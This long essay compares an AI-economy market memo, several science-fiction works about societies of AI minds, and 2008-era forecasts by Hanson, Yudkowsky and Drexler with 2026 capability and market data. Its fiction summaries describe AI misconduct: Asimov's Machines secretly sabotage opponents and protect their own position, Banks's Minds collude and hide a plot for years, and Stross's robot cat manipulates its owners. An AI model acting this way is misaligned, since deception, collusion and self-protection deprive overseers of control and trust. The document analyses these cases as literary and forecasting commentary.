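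Flight and Citrini disagree most about whether new jobs for people will replace the ones AI takes. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would lead to a 15-hour working week. Flight says he was wrong because he underestimated how many new things people would want. Citrini's narrator accepts that new jobs have always appeared in the past, but says those jobs needed people, whereas AI can do the new ones too. Past automation can't settle the disagreement, because no earlier machine could learn the replacement jobs.

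Krugman agrees that AI may disrupt many businesses, but he is sure that Citrini is wrong about the wider economy. Streaming wiped out video rental shops within a few years without causing a recession. The one exception he sees is if the losers have such large debts that they cut their spending more than the winners increase theirs, and he finds no evidence for it. Krugman doesn't discuss the memo's passages on private credit and mortgages, which describe this exception. They explain how debt could make things worse, but Citrini doesn't estimate how many borrowers would have to lose their income before it did.

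Some commenters on the LessWrong post asked why the Federal Reserve couldn't just create money and hand it out. Others replied that the memo describes an unlikely bad outcome, and that a 95% chance of the right response still leaves a 5% chance of the wrong one. This is a fair defence of the memo as a warning, but it implies that readers should give the scenario a probability of a few per cent.

Some history supports a milder claim, that workers can miss out on growth for decades. Lichtenberg describes "Engels' pause", a period of early British industrialisation when output per person grew while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen, who named it, thinks Britain and the United States have been in another since the early 1970s. But output kept growing during both periods, so they are not evidence that growth destroys itself when wages stagnate.

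### Why so many people read it

Krugman compares the memo to Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, broadcast on 30 October 1938 as news reports about a Martian invasion. Thousands of Americans panicked even though the programme occasionally announced that it was a drama. Krugman thinks they were ready to panic because the Depression had just worsened and war was approaching in Europe, and that investors in February 2026 were nervous for reasons of their own. The comparison fits the form and the mood better than the audience, since the listeners who fled had mistaken fiction for news, while investors could know exactly what they were reading and still sell.

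The memo shows that a story without a leading lab, a villain or a superintelligence can reach a mass audience. ArchUp's *June 2028*, on an architecture website, claims the memo had more than 23 million views on X, though a view may not mean that anyone read it. Bettors could trade on the scenario within three days. By April, Citrini was joking about receiving death threats.

One success isn't enough to establish which features mattered, but several plausibly did. According to Fortune (2026), James van Geelen, who founded Citrini, already had a large following for his investment ideas and had spoken in April 2025 of a "sword of Damocles" hanging over office workers. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against mortgages before 2008, shared the memo with the words "And you think I'm bearish." Neither advantage came from the memo's form, and a memo by an unknown author might have gone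 unnoticed.

The memo also gave readers an immediate reason to act, because it names companies whose shares they might own and whose prices they could check the next morning. Critch's production web gives no such reason, since it has neither company names nor dates. The steps in the memo are familiar too. A reader who has never thought about AI research can follow a layoff, a missed payment and a falling house price without having to imagine a mind cleverer than any human.

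Finally, Citrini borrowed a format that its readers already trusted. A real macro memo from Citrini Research lists the firm's previous calls and marks whether each came true, and the narrator of 2028 refers to the firm's earlier memos in the same way. The resemblance probably made the disclaimer easier to overlook. Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) ran the scenario under a headline saying that the S&P 500 was "to drop 38%" by June 2028. Yet in *Macro Memo*, a real memo from June 2026, Citrini (2026) described itself as "medium-term bullish" on American shares.

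## Science fiction about societies of many AI minds

Citrini used an investor's memo to describe an economy in which nobody decides the outcome. Novelists had been working for decades on how to portray such worlds, and they often had to keep readers interested for hundreds of pages.

### Four Machines and a late canal

Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is set in 2052, when the world has four Regions and a Machine in each one calculates what its farms, mines and factories should produce. War and unemployment have disappeared, but small faults have appeared. A steel company has made 20,000 tons too much, and a canal in Mexico is two months late. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, visits the four regional officials to find out why. He learns that people behind the faults belong to a movement that opposes the Machines. He suspects them of ignoring the Machines'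 instructions and wants to ban the movement.

Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, explains that the Machines would have taken disobedience into account. They caused the faults themselves, so that their opponents would lose their jobs and be unable to do damage. Asimov's robots may not harm a human being, and the Machines have extended this rule to humanity as a whole. They judge that humanity needs them, so they protect themselves while hurting as few people as little as possible.

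In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", readers learn about the Machines' control mostly through conversation, and the characters have nothing left to decide at the end. Byerley says humanity has lost its say in its own future, and Calvin replies that it never really had one, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces it didn't understand. Asimov doesn't say when the loss happened. His world has four Machines, but they follow one rule and reach the same conclusions, so it is close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Readers have to take Calvin's word for most of this, since nobody in the story tests her explanation.

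### Settled societies and threats from outside

Iain M. Banks set a series of novels in the Culture, a rich interstellar society without money. Its citizens include humans and Minds, enormously intelligent AIs that run its ships and artificial worlds. People in the Culture rarely lack anything, which makes it harder to write novels about them.

In Banks's *Excession* (1996), a black sphere that no Mind can explain appears in space. Banks calls such a thing an Outside Context Problem, a threat so far beyond a society's experience that most societies meet only one. A committee of Minds discusses the sphere, and Banks prints many of their messages, with the names of sender and recipient at the top. The messages gradually reveal that a few Minds have conspired to let the Affront, a species that enjoys cruelty, capture a store of old Culture warships, which gives the Culture a reason to fight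 the Affront and reform it. Other Minds investigate. The war is short, the sphere leaves, and the Culture carries on much as before.

The novel contains a crisis that looks decisive but settles very little. It also shows the kind of collusion that Drexler hoped variety among AI systems would make fragile. The Minds have different characters and opinions, yet a small group keeps a secret for years before it comes out. The ships' messages are hard to follow because the reader must tell many of them apart by name and tone. Banks adds a human story about a couple whose relationship ended badly forty years earlier, but it has little effect on the war.

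Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997) begins in 2975, when most people live as software in communities called polises. The first chapter describes, step by step, how a polis builds a new mind that has no parents. Many pages pass before the mind becomes aware of itself and takes the name Yatima. Citizens of a polis don't need to work or die, and they spend much of their time on mathematics, art and friendship.

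In Greg Egan's *Diaspora*, two neutron stars collide in 2996, and the radiation kills nearly everything living on Earth's surface. Yatima, a software mind, goes to warn the humans who still have bodies and offers to copy them into software, but many refuse. Later, one polis, a society of software minds, sends a thousand copies of itself to different stars, partly to find out why physicists failed to predict the collision. No faction, market or machine caused the disaster, and the polises survive it easily. Because the crisis comes from outside, Egan can describe a stable society of minds in detail, but the plot does little to test that society.

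### Companies that outgrow their customers

A story about a society that is still changing can draw its plot from those changes. *Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) follows three generations of one family through the kind of economy Critch later described. Stross wrote the book over five years and first published its nine chapters as separate magazine stories.

In the opening chapter, Manfred Macx travels around Europe giving business ideas away. He patents them, signs the rights over to a foundation, and lives on gifts from the grateful people he makes rich. One patent covers using software to generate and patent every possible variation on an invention. A caller who claims to be an AI working for the former KGB asks him for help defecting and worries about being sued for copyright infringement.

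The most relevant passage is a news item on Manfred's glasses. The companies formed from the break-up of Microsoft have automated their legal departments, and they create subsidiaries, sell shares in them and swap ownership so quickly that a company no longer exists when its tax bill arrives. The same staff keep working on the same software in the same offices in Mumbai. Auditors in Critch's story lose track of firms that leave the banks, whereas Stross's tax collectors lose track because the legal system still works at human speed, and nobody has broken a rule that could be enforced in time.

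In the later chapters of Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, companies and other descendants of human software take the inner planets apart to build computers. They trade in a system called Economics 2.0, which an ordinary human mind can't take part in. People who want to join have to change until little about them is human, and most who stay human end up as refugees further from the Sun.

The book's characters can't agree on when the decisive moment happened, or whether there was one, even though the three parts are titled "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity". On a voyage to another star, one of them argues that it happened in 1969, when the first message crossed the network that became the internet. Much of the important change happens in the gaps of years between chapters, which Stross covers in passages of general news, some of which report how much computing power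 the solar system now has. The family provides continuity, as in many long historical novels.

The story returns to a single schemer at the end. The family's robot cat, Aineko, began as a toy but has become far more intelligent than its owners and has been manipulating them for decades. The cat did not cause the economic transformation, so the solar system would be in much the same state without it. Unlike the economy, though, the cat is a character readers can blame for the family's troubles.

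### Pets on a discontinued platform

In *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (Chiang, 2010), the company Blue Gamma breeds digients, software creatures that live in an online world called Data Earth and learn from their owners as children do. Ana, a former zookeeper, trains them, and Derek designs their faces. The novella follows Ana, Derek and their digients for more than a decade, and no machine in it threatens anybody. Strange Horizons, a science fiction magazine, describes the story as the rise and fall of the digients' popularity, told through the few people who keep raising them.

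Nearly every turn in the story is a business event. A hundred thousand customers buy digients in the first year, and Blue Gamma makes its money by charging for virtual food. As the digients grow up, they become demanding, owners switch them off, and income falls. The company then breeds a type that will stay docile forever. Caplan expected employers to choose this trait in ems, but Blue Gamma's customers want pets. Too few buy the docile kind, and the company closes. A few years later, after a recession, Data Earth merges into a larger rival. The company that wrote the digients' software no longer exists to convert it, so Ana's digient Jax is left in a private copy of Data Earth that Chiang calls "a ghost town the size of a planet".

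The owners get quotes for the conversion, and the price would be reasonable for a firm with several hundred thousand customers. At an invented price of $2 million, 400,000 customers would pay $5 each, but the user group's remaining members, about twenty people, would have to pay $100,000 each. The digients' world shrinks because other people have moved on, without anyone deciding that the digients should disappear. The cost per person rises with each owner who leaves.

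Chiang shows what this means for the digients mainly through small losses. Tibo's owner switches him off for a month. When Tibo returns, he insists that a trip from before the break was yesterday, and he is sad about the missing month once his friends convince him otherwise. When a digient learns a swear word just before the product launch, the company restores all of them from a copy made three days earlier, which also deletes their memory of rolling down a hill for the first time. Another owner tries to protect his digient, Voyl, by turning him into a corporation, since the law already lets corporations own property and sue. This reverses what happens in Stross's book, where companies turn into something like minds.

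At times the story could turn into a thriller. Hackers break Data Earth's security, and someone copies a digient and broadcasts a video of its torture. Ana switches Jax off to protect him. A month later the platform's owner releases a security upgrade, and ordinary life resumes. Chiang moves on with sentences such as "Two more years pass. Life goes on." The chapter headings come from a chart of child development, with labels such as "theory of mind" and "socialization" along a line marked in months, so the book is organized around the digients' growth rather than the company's fortunes.

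Wolfe (2010), in *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Ted Chiang*, notes that earlier stories about software minds on outdated platforms mostly took the minds' point of view and revealed late how much time had passed outside. Chiang's novella takes the human owners' point of view, so readers see the decline as it happens. Gordon writes in *Winsome Ghosts in the Machine*, a review of the novella, that the owners are as caught up in the commercial system as their digients.

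Money is the main problem again in the last chapters. A company that wants to sell digients as sexual partners offers to pay for the conversion. Derek accepts for his own digients, partly so that Ana won't take a job that requires a drug to make her love another firm's product. A reader's review, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (Thomcat, 2016), marks the book down for ending abruptly with most of the characters' futures unresolved. That is a fair description, and the subject probably required such an ending. A crash or a rescue would have resolved the story, but it would also have suggested that the digients' fate depended on one event.

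### A worker described as a file

"Lena" (2021), by the British programmer Sam Hughes, who writes as qntm, is written entirely as an encyclopaedia article about MMAcevedo, the first working copy of a human brain. A teacher of science fiction who writes the blog Less Accurate Grandmother calls it a "hermit-crab story", meaning one that takes the form of another kind of document. According to Mercator (2023), in *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective*, the article follows the copy from its rise in 2031 to its overuse and eventual obsolescence.

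qntm's fictional article explains which kinds of work a copy of a scanned man's mind does well, how to get it to cooperate, and how soon it breaks down under heavy use. In the story, courts have ruled that the man can't control what people do with the copies. Each copy's memories end in 2031, so it becomes less useful as language and the world change. The tone is calm throughout, and readers are left to recognize the horror themselves. Hanson thought owners would gain little by forcing ems to work, but in qntm's article, making a copy cooperate is a routine procedure.

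The story isn't evidence against Hanson, because qntm chose the details to make a point. A commenter in *Lena by qntm (2021)*, a forum thread by stickynotememo, calls the story "a parable, not a prediction of the future", about slavery and labour rights. The commenter notices that users have to win the copy's cooperation every time they start it, when they could win it once and save the result. Hanson's example of a surgeon uses this method, with the hospital saving a copy of the surgeon after a good night's sleep. In 2022 qntm published a post titled "'Lena' Isn't about Uploading". Mercator nevertheless finds the comparison with today's language models interesting, since the article treats the copied brain as a tool.

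### Do these stories need a hero and a climax?

| Work | Whom or what the reader follows | Does an event settle the outcome? | What this costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Evitable Conflict" | An official asking questions | No, it was settled before the story opens | Much of the story is explanation |
| *Excession* | Minds' messages and an unhappy couple | A crisis comes and passes | Many names, and a human plot with little effect |
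| *Diaspora* | One software citizen | Natural disasters, which no one in the society causes | The society's own politics hardly matter |
| Stross | A family | No, though a hidden schemer appears | Much of the change happens between chapters |
| Chiang | Two owners and their digients | No | An ending that leaves readers unsatisfied |
| "Lena" | A file | No | Nobody to watch making a choice |

Writers can do without a climax more easily than without a character. Of the six works, only "Lena", which is a few pages long, has no character. Asimov's story is also short, while the full-length novels *Excession* and *Diaspora* bring in a large external crisis. Six works chosen for their subject can't establish a rule, but it makes sense that longer works would rely more on events, since readers will follow an idea without an event more readily in a short story than in a novel.

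In *AI 2027*, readers follow a committee whose vote changes the world. In Chiang's story they follow Ana, who can't save Data Earth and whose choices matter because they determine what happens to Jax. A scenario writer who wants to describe a world without a decisive moment could likewise follow someone who has to live with the economy while it changes for reasons outside that person's control. The risk is that readers remember the person and forget what drives the economy, which is partly why Chiang spends so much time on prices, platforms and customer numbers.

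### What reached the non-fiction

Buterin is the clearest case of influence. In *My techno-optimism*, he describes asking people for any depiction of a future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in. The answer he heard most often was the Culture. He found the important roles humans play in those books implausible, since the Minds could do everything better. He then says he fears that people in a friendly world of superintelligent AIs would be little more than pets, so Banks gave him the best available version of a view he went on to reject. Elon Musk named SpaceX's landing platforms after Culture ships, which shows that he likes the books but gives little evidence of how they affected his plans.

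Science fiction influenced Hanson in a more general way. He acknowledges in *The Age of Em* that it had used copied minds for decades, but he bases his predictions about wages and cities on economics. His 1994 article came out years before *Accelerando* and "Lena", so neither could have shaped its main argument. The article may instead have influenced *Accelerando*. It appeared in *Extropy*, the magazine of a 1990s movement of technological optimists, and one of the investors Manfred meets in Stross's first chapter specialises in "extropian investment fields". Stross therefore knew of the movement, though he may not have read Hanson.

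Drexler's and Critch's ideas only resemble the fiction. Asimov's Machines take in data and return instructions, much as Drexler's planning services return options, and Stross's companies, like Critch's, trade their way beyond human control. But Drexler reasons from how developers build software and Critch from how firms compete, so either could have reached his conclusions without reading fiction.

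Two of these writers have since made the argument in nonfiction. In a 2017 talk at a hacker conference in Germany, Stross described corporations as very old, very slow AIs that already pursue goals their human members don't share. In an essay for BuzzFeed News the same year, Chiang argued that when people in Silicon Valley imagine a superintelligence that pursues one aim whatever the damage, they are describing how their own companies behave.

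## How the pre-2020 pictures compare with what has happened

Hanson, Yudkowsky and Drexler all wrote before anyone had built a language model that could hold a conversation. Drexler published his report in January 2019, and a month later OpenAI described GPT-2, an early relative of the models behind today's chatbots. These models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text, and large ones turned out to be able to translate, answer questions and write programs as well. None of the three men had expected AI to develop this way. Readers can now check some of their many claims about how AI would come to surpass people, but nobody can yet test what they wrote about life after that.

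*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), by the LessWrong writer 1a3orn, is the most careful check of the 2008 debate. The writer reread the 700 pages that collect the debate and its sequels, looking for predictions on which strong evidence had since arrived. Keeping to one document made it harder to cherry-pick anyone's best or worst moments. For each prediction, 1a3orn asked who would have been more surprised by the next fifteen years, a reader who believed Hanson or one who believed Yudkowsky.

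1a3orn concluded from a small sample that Hanson's predictions did a little better than Yudkowsky's, but that a reader who gave enough weight to Yudkowsky's best prediction could rate the two equally. The table lists those predictions alongside Drexler's expectations and what has happened since.

| Expectation | Who held it | What has happened | How it looks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will have to write common sense into a database before AI can learn well | Hanson | Language models picked it up from ordinary text | Wrong |
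| Copied brains will probably arrive before hand-written AI | Hanson, by a small margin | AI is far ahead | Almost certainly wrong |
| AIs will find it hard to share what they have learned | Yudkowsky | Models learn from one another's answers, but seldom from one another's insides | Mostly wrong, though disputed |
| Improvements will stay inside the project that makes them | Yudkowsky | Rivals catch up within months | Wrong so far |
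| Insight will matter far more than computing power | Yudkowsky | Developers used both, in enormous quantities of the second | Wrong |
| A good enough design can do without most human knowledge | Yudkowsky | True of the game of Go, but general models train on human writing | Unclear |
| General ability will need a complicated design | Both, to different degrees | One fairly simple design, scaled up, does many things | Wrong, and people dispute who was closer |
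| General ability will lie in a collection of services | Drexler | A few general models, which people adapt to many tasks | Half right |
| AI will speed up AI research one task at a time | Drexler | It has begun to | Right so far |

### The knowledge nobody had to type in

Yudkowsky's clearest win was on Cyc, Lenat's hand-written database of common sense, which Hanson admired. Yudkowsky had proposed testing any program that is supposed to know things by replacing every English word in it with a random string of letters and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but Cyc would lose nearly everything, he argued, because its entry saying that Bob works as an engineer means something only to a person who already knows what engineers are.

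The company behind Cyc still has customers, and they can inspect the reasoning behind its answers, which is hard to do with a neural network. 1a3orn allowed that Cyc might yet recover but still judged that Yudkowsky was right on this point, since language models do almost everything better. In the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), the LessWrong writer Zack Davis found a more specific mistake. Hanson had predicted that AIs able to use Cyc would be feasible well before AIs able to use "random human writings", but AIs that use human writings came first, and nobody needed the kind that uses Cyc.

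Hanson was wrong about how AI would get its knowledge, but he may have been right that it needs a great deal. He once said that a few people with better-designed brains, left in a forest, would still be outcompeted by the rest of us, because we have a civilisation's accumulated know-how. Yudkowsky thought that a good enough design could rebuild most of that know-how quickly. In 2017 he cited as evidence AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go in three days by playing against itself and became better than programs that had learned from human games. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for quick progress in narrow tools.

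More general systems have relied heavily on people. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II started from human games, and the developers of GPT-4 and similar models train them on much of what people have written. Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model credited 18 people for work on the data, more than it credited for the model's design. 1a3orn thought this favoured Hanson if language models lead to general AI, but did not reach a verdict either way. Developers have since added much more training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which relies less on human writing. But they still train the models on human writing first, so the question is about as open as it was.

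### Whether one AI's learning helps another

The dispute about sharing matters most for whether one system pulls ahead or the whole economy speeds up. Yudkowsky had expected AI designs to stay too different for sharing, while Hanson had expected them to converge, as they have. Nearly everyone now uses neural networks, and most of the best-known systems use one type, the transformer, so a better transformer helps with speech, images and text alike. 1a3orn also pointed out that developers can attach a language model to a system that handles pictures, and can combine two image generators by averaging the numbers inside them. On this evidence, Yudkowsky's "different languages" view looked mistaken.

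Several people disagreed in the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Averaging two models works when they began as the same model and diverged late in training, which is seldom true of models from different companies. One commenter doubted that anyone could teach one model fact X and another fact Y, then easily give both facts to each. Another noted that companies mostly throw away their old models and train new ones from scratch. This waste would be very surprising on Hanson's view but expected on Yudkowsky's.

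A reply in the same discussion described a cheaper method. Hobbyists were already improving small public models by training them on answers written by GPT-4, a technique known as distillation. By 2026 it had become a commercial issue. *Open-weight models*, a collection of work by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes an April 2026 newsletter on whether Chinese companies and companies that publish their models can keep up with the leaders through distillation.

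Yudkowsky seems to have been largely right that one mind can't simply read another's concepts, at least with current methods. But a rival can erode a leader's advantage whether it gets the leader's gains by copying numbers, reading a paper, hiring an engineer or training on the leader's output. Counting all of these routes, Hanson seems to have done better on whether a leader's gains stay put.

The evidence does not cover Yudkowsky's strongest version of the claim, which was about an AI editing its own code. People still direct most of the changes to today's models, and they spread improvements by publishing their results and moving between employers. If AIs take over that work inside a single company and have no colleagues elsewhere, improvements might spread more slowly than they do now.

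### Computing power, and who can afford it

Yudkowsky was far off about computing power. In 2008 he guessed that someone who knew how could run a mind about as smart as a person's on a desktop computer of the day, or perhaps one from 1996. Hanson had written that AI's successes come when hardware gets cheap enough for people to apply old methods more vigorously, which is a fair description of what followed. In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition program, set off the current boom. Neural networks were an old idea, but AlexNet's makers ran theirs on graphics chips, which let them train a far larger one in about a week. According to 1a3orn, the computing power used in the largest training runs then doubled every six months until 2020. Sixteen doublings is an increase of about 65,000 times.

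The objections here are stronger than those about Cyc. One commenter argued that if modern chips were sent back to 2008, people might or might not have worked out what to do with them, whereas with the papers that explain modern methods they would have got a long way on the computers they had. Another recalled estimates by Epoch AI that better methods were by then contributing more than extra hardware, and a third put the split at roughly half and half. Others pointed out that training a model takes vast computing power but running it takes much less, so a laptop can run a small one. 1a3orn answered that the models that fit on a laptop are much less capable than the best ones, and that they don't keep learning, which a human-level mind would presumably have to do.

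Yudkowsky later attributed the reliance on hardware to researchers' inability to find more efficient methods. He may be right, since nobody can rule out an undiscovered design that would run a human-level mind on a 2008 desktop. But his expectation about how AI would actually arrive was wrong.

The idea that a mind could fit on an old desktop has failed, and this changes how the scenario unfolds. Such a mind could appear in a basement with no warning, but one that needs a warehouse of chips also needs a building, electricity and investors, which make it harder to develop unnoticed. In the discussion under Jotto999's post, Christiano called this one of the foundations of the 2008 dispute. He wrote that the debate had been about a small group taking over the world with AI, and that by 2022 AI projects cost billions of dollars and were growing quickly.

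Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, disagreed. He thought OpenAI had about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3, and that small teams often beat large ones at writing software. Ten months later Davis counted about 290 people in OpenAI's credits for GPT-4. Habryka accepted that this was evidence against his view, and said he had moved away from it over the past year. He still expected groups of fewer than a dozen people to stay within about a year of the leaders.

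Christiano also thought that companies were behaving more like Hanson's economy than like UberTool, the imaginary firm that keeps its tools to itself, because everyone was selling AI coding tools as products. That described 2022 well but fits slightly less well now. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws by itself, and that chosen partners had already been using it to repair their programs before any public release. In June, 21 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model appeared. Anthropic wasn't acting like UberTool, since it shared the tool, and for a defensive purpose, but for a time it alone decided who could use it.

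### Simpler than either man expected

Yudkowsky does not accept that he lost the argument with Hanson. He has said that reality turned out to be further from Hanson's position than his own was. Hanson thought AI would need separate work for each kind of skill. Yudkowsky thought one design could cover many skills but would have to be intricate. GPT-3 then covered a wide range of skills with a simpler design than Yudkowsky had in mind.

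1a3orn looked for this prediction in the debate and searched the text for the examples Yudkowsky remembered using, such as the human brain having no special region for designing cars, but they weren't there. Yudkowsky had argued that a human-level AI would be able to do many kinds of work, but had said little that was clear about simplicity.

Yudkowsky said that about ten insights, and possibly only one or two important ones, separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI. Hanson expected thousands of small ones. 1a3orn thought recent progress looked more like Hanson's account, and cited a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. A commenter replied that the transformer is one fairly simple idea, that most of the difference between the two models was computing power, and that the hundred small improvements would turn out to be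 one or two as people understood them better. Both descriptions fit the same events, depending on whether one counts the ideas or the work needed to make them useful.

Christiano's verdict was also split. He thought Yudkowsky looked unusually good on whether general methods would beat separate engineering for each skill, and on whether AI would matter soon. Hanson had estimated that AI might take about 300 years, partly by asking researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability in the past 20 years. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy-making in people and machines, had answered 5%. At that rate, the whole distance would take 400 years. In 2022 Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten puzzles of the kind she worked on, in which a program must continue a pattern of letters, and it solved nine.

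Commenting on the surprise, Yudkowsky wrote that simple systems had improved so fast with extra computing power that he could now imagine people scaling one up to human level or somewhat beyond without the self-improvement he had thought necessary. That made it more plausible to him that the world could spend a while with quite powerful AI before any foom began. He doubted that this would help anybody. Still, it is a concession from the person who argued hardest that there would be a decisive moment, because a longer period at roughly human level would give many firms and governments time to act.

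### One model for many jobs

Drexler's model of AI services was more recent, but one part of it went out of date almost at once. The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that Drexler's report had left out foundation models, which developers train once on a wide range of material and then adapt cheaply to particular jobs. He thought readers of the report would have pictured companies training a separate model for each task, starting with the cheapest tasks and slowly working through the economy.

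Barnett explained the difference with invented prices. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task from scratch. Ten tasks cost $10 trillion, so companies automate them one at a time as they can afford to. Now suppose that a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion more. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten together cost $1,009 billion. Companies can automate almost nothing for years, until they can afford the general model, and soon afterwards they can automate almost anything. This change is much more sudden than in Drexler's picture or Hanson's, although no single machine has rebelled and nobody has taken over.

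How sudden the change would be depends on whether the first useful general model can already do most jobs. Barnett thought generality grows smoothly as developers spend more on training. But he guessed that going from models general enough for a few valuable tasks to models general enough for almost everything would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times more computing power. At the low end, he expected a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

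Training the best general model costs so much that only a few firms can do it, which limits the number of independent powers. Barnett thought a firm using a hundredth of the leader's computing power would have almost no customers. Most AI products would descend from those few models, so a fault in one model could turn up everywhere. Barnett thought one advantage was that governments can watch a handful of firms more easily than thousands.

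Barnett regarded all this as an update to the services model. Kokotajlo thought it was closer to a refutation. Every copy of GPT-4 has the same memories and, apart from the effects of its instructions, much the same values, so he expected a powerful successor to behave more like one agent in many places than like an economy. Barnett answered that GPT-4 did limited jobs for clients and made no plans with its other copies, which is what Drexler meant by a service. Three years later, companies sell systems that work alone for hours on an assignment, which is the direction Kokotajlo expected, but clients still set most of the assignments, which fits Barnett's description.

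When Drexler reassessed his report in 2023, he thought the abstract model fitted the facts quite well, though the technology was unlike anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems supplying specialised services, but now one model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He took this to show that general ability makes specialisation easier, since people can fit a general model to a narrow role with a little extra training or just some instructions. He also pointed to models that write training data for other models or grade their answers, which is AI improving AI without any system rewriting itself, as he had described.

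He also conceded that language models significantly, though not decisively, undercut his argument that a single general agent would be far more complicated to build than a set of services. He thought general agents might be within easier reach than he had supposed. Language models did not reassure him, however. He wrote that they have no goals of their own but that, with the right prompt, one will play an AI that plans to conquer the world. He still saw no good argument for building a single powerful agent, and he expected the main danger to come from people misusing the technology.

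Drexler's assessment of his own work deserves some suspicion. His services model is also hard to disprove, because nearly any product sold to do a job counts as a service, but its more specific claims can be tested. He predicted poorly where general ability would be found and predicted well how AI would enter research. His preference for services over agents is advice, so events can't confirm or refute it.

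### Copied brains

1a3orn judged that Yudkowsky was right about AI arriving before emulations, but counted this as a small point in his favour because both men had stressed how uncertain their dates were. 1a3orn also thought that emulations looked as distant in 2023 as they had in 2008. Biologists have made more progress since 2008 than that suggests. At that time they had a complete wiring diagram for one animal, a worm with 302 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a diagram for the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 139,000. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, along with recordings of activity in many of the same cells. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and fills more than a million cubic millimetres.

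Hanson's recipe also needs good models of each kind of cell, and progress on those is slower. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's wiring diagram into a simulation that correctly predicted a number of the neurons that help start feeding when the fly tastes sugar. The simulation treats every neuron as the same simple unit and does not learn. The result is impressive for such a crude model, but the simulation is far from a copy that keeps the original's memories and skills. No laboratory has made a working copy of any individual mammal's brain.

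Events have tested hardly anything in *The Age of Em*. Its predictions about clans, spurs and crowded cities all depend on ems being the next great change, and it now looks very likely that AI will be. Its wage argument requires only workers that employers can copy cheaply, so AI may test it instead.

### Has ability spread or pooled?

A world of many powers needs several developers who stay close to one another in capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of language models into one score, is the best-known measure of this. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, led the index for about a year, and Epoch AI notes that no model since has led for nearly as long. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, when Anthropic's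 Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's run, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. These figures run to mid-2026.

Yudkowsky's picture would fit events much better if one model had taken the lead and kept it. But the count of lead changes includes cases where a company replaces its own best model. By the scores Epoch published with its finding, OpenAI's GPT-5 series held first place from August 2025 to June 2026, except for about three weeks at the end of 2025 when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. The top model changed about every six weeks in that period, mostly because OpenAI replaced its own models.

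Even that depends on small differences. The scores below come from the same table.

| Model | Developer | Released in 2026 | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 19 February | 155.1 | 152.5–163.0 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 8 April | 154.6 | 151.1–162.4 |
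| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | 19 May | 153.2 | 150.8–160.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June | 152.7 | 149.0–159.7 |

OpenAI and Anthropic are effectively tied. All six ranges include 159, but some of the uncertainty probably affects every score together, which would make the order more certain than the ranges suggest. The slightly older scores that Epoch AI published in May give Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 instead of 155.1, which would have put Google in the lead for two weeks in February and March. In the later scores, Google never leads. Some of the 17 changes may also depend on which set of scores is used.

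A second measure is how far the best open-weight models, which anybody can download, lag behind the best closed ones. Companies that publish a model's weights give up control over who runs it, so a short lag means that the leaders' abilities soon reach everyone with enough computers. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January, compared with its earlier estimate of three months.

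The lag is longer than four months by other measures. The four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Measuring in months and measuring in points can give different results because the best score rises in jumps. Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 on its release in June 2026, a level Gemini 3 Pro had passed almost seven months earlier.

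*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't have trained on. It found that the public tests understate open models' lag by nearly a factor of two. The post also warns that tests can overstate the lag, since testers often run open models through outside services that may degrade them. A reasonable range for the lag is perhaps four to eight months, which is short by the standards of most industries but about as long as the whole decisive period in *AI 2027*, or longer.

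Epoch AI found that every model to reach the top of its index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Because two countries have AI of nearly the same quality, there is more than one AI power, but there are fewer than the number of models suggests.

Money is concentrating in a few companies faster than ability is. After first-quarter results in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, according to the *Financial Times*. Not all of it is for AI, but developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from these same companies. This concentration is what one would expect from Barnett's argument about fixed costs. Hanson was right to emphasize computing power over insight, but the importance of computing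 power has helped to produce an industry with far fewer independent builders than the large community of toolmakers he described, each adding a little.

Counting AI agents doesn't help, since one developer can run any number of them, and agents that share a developer are not independent parties.

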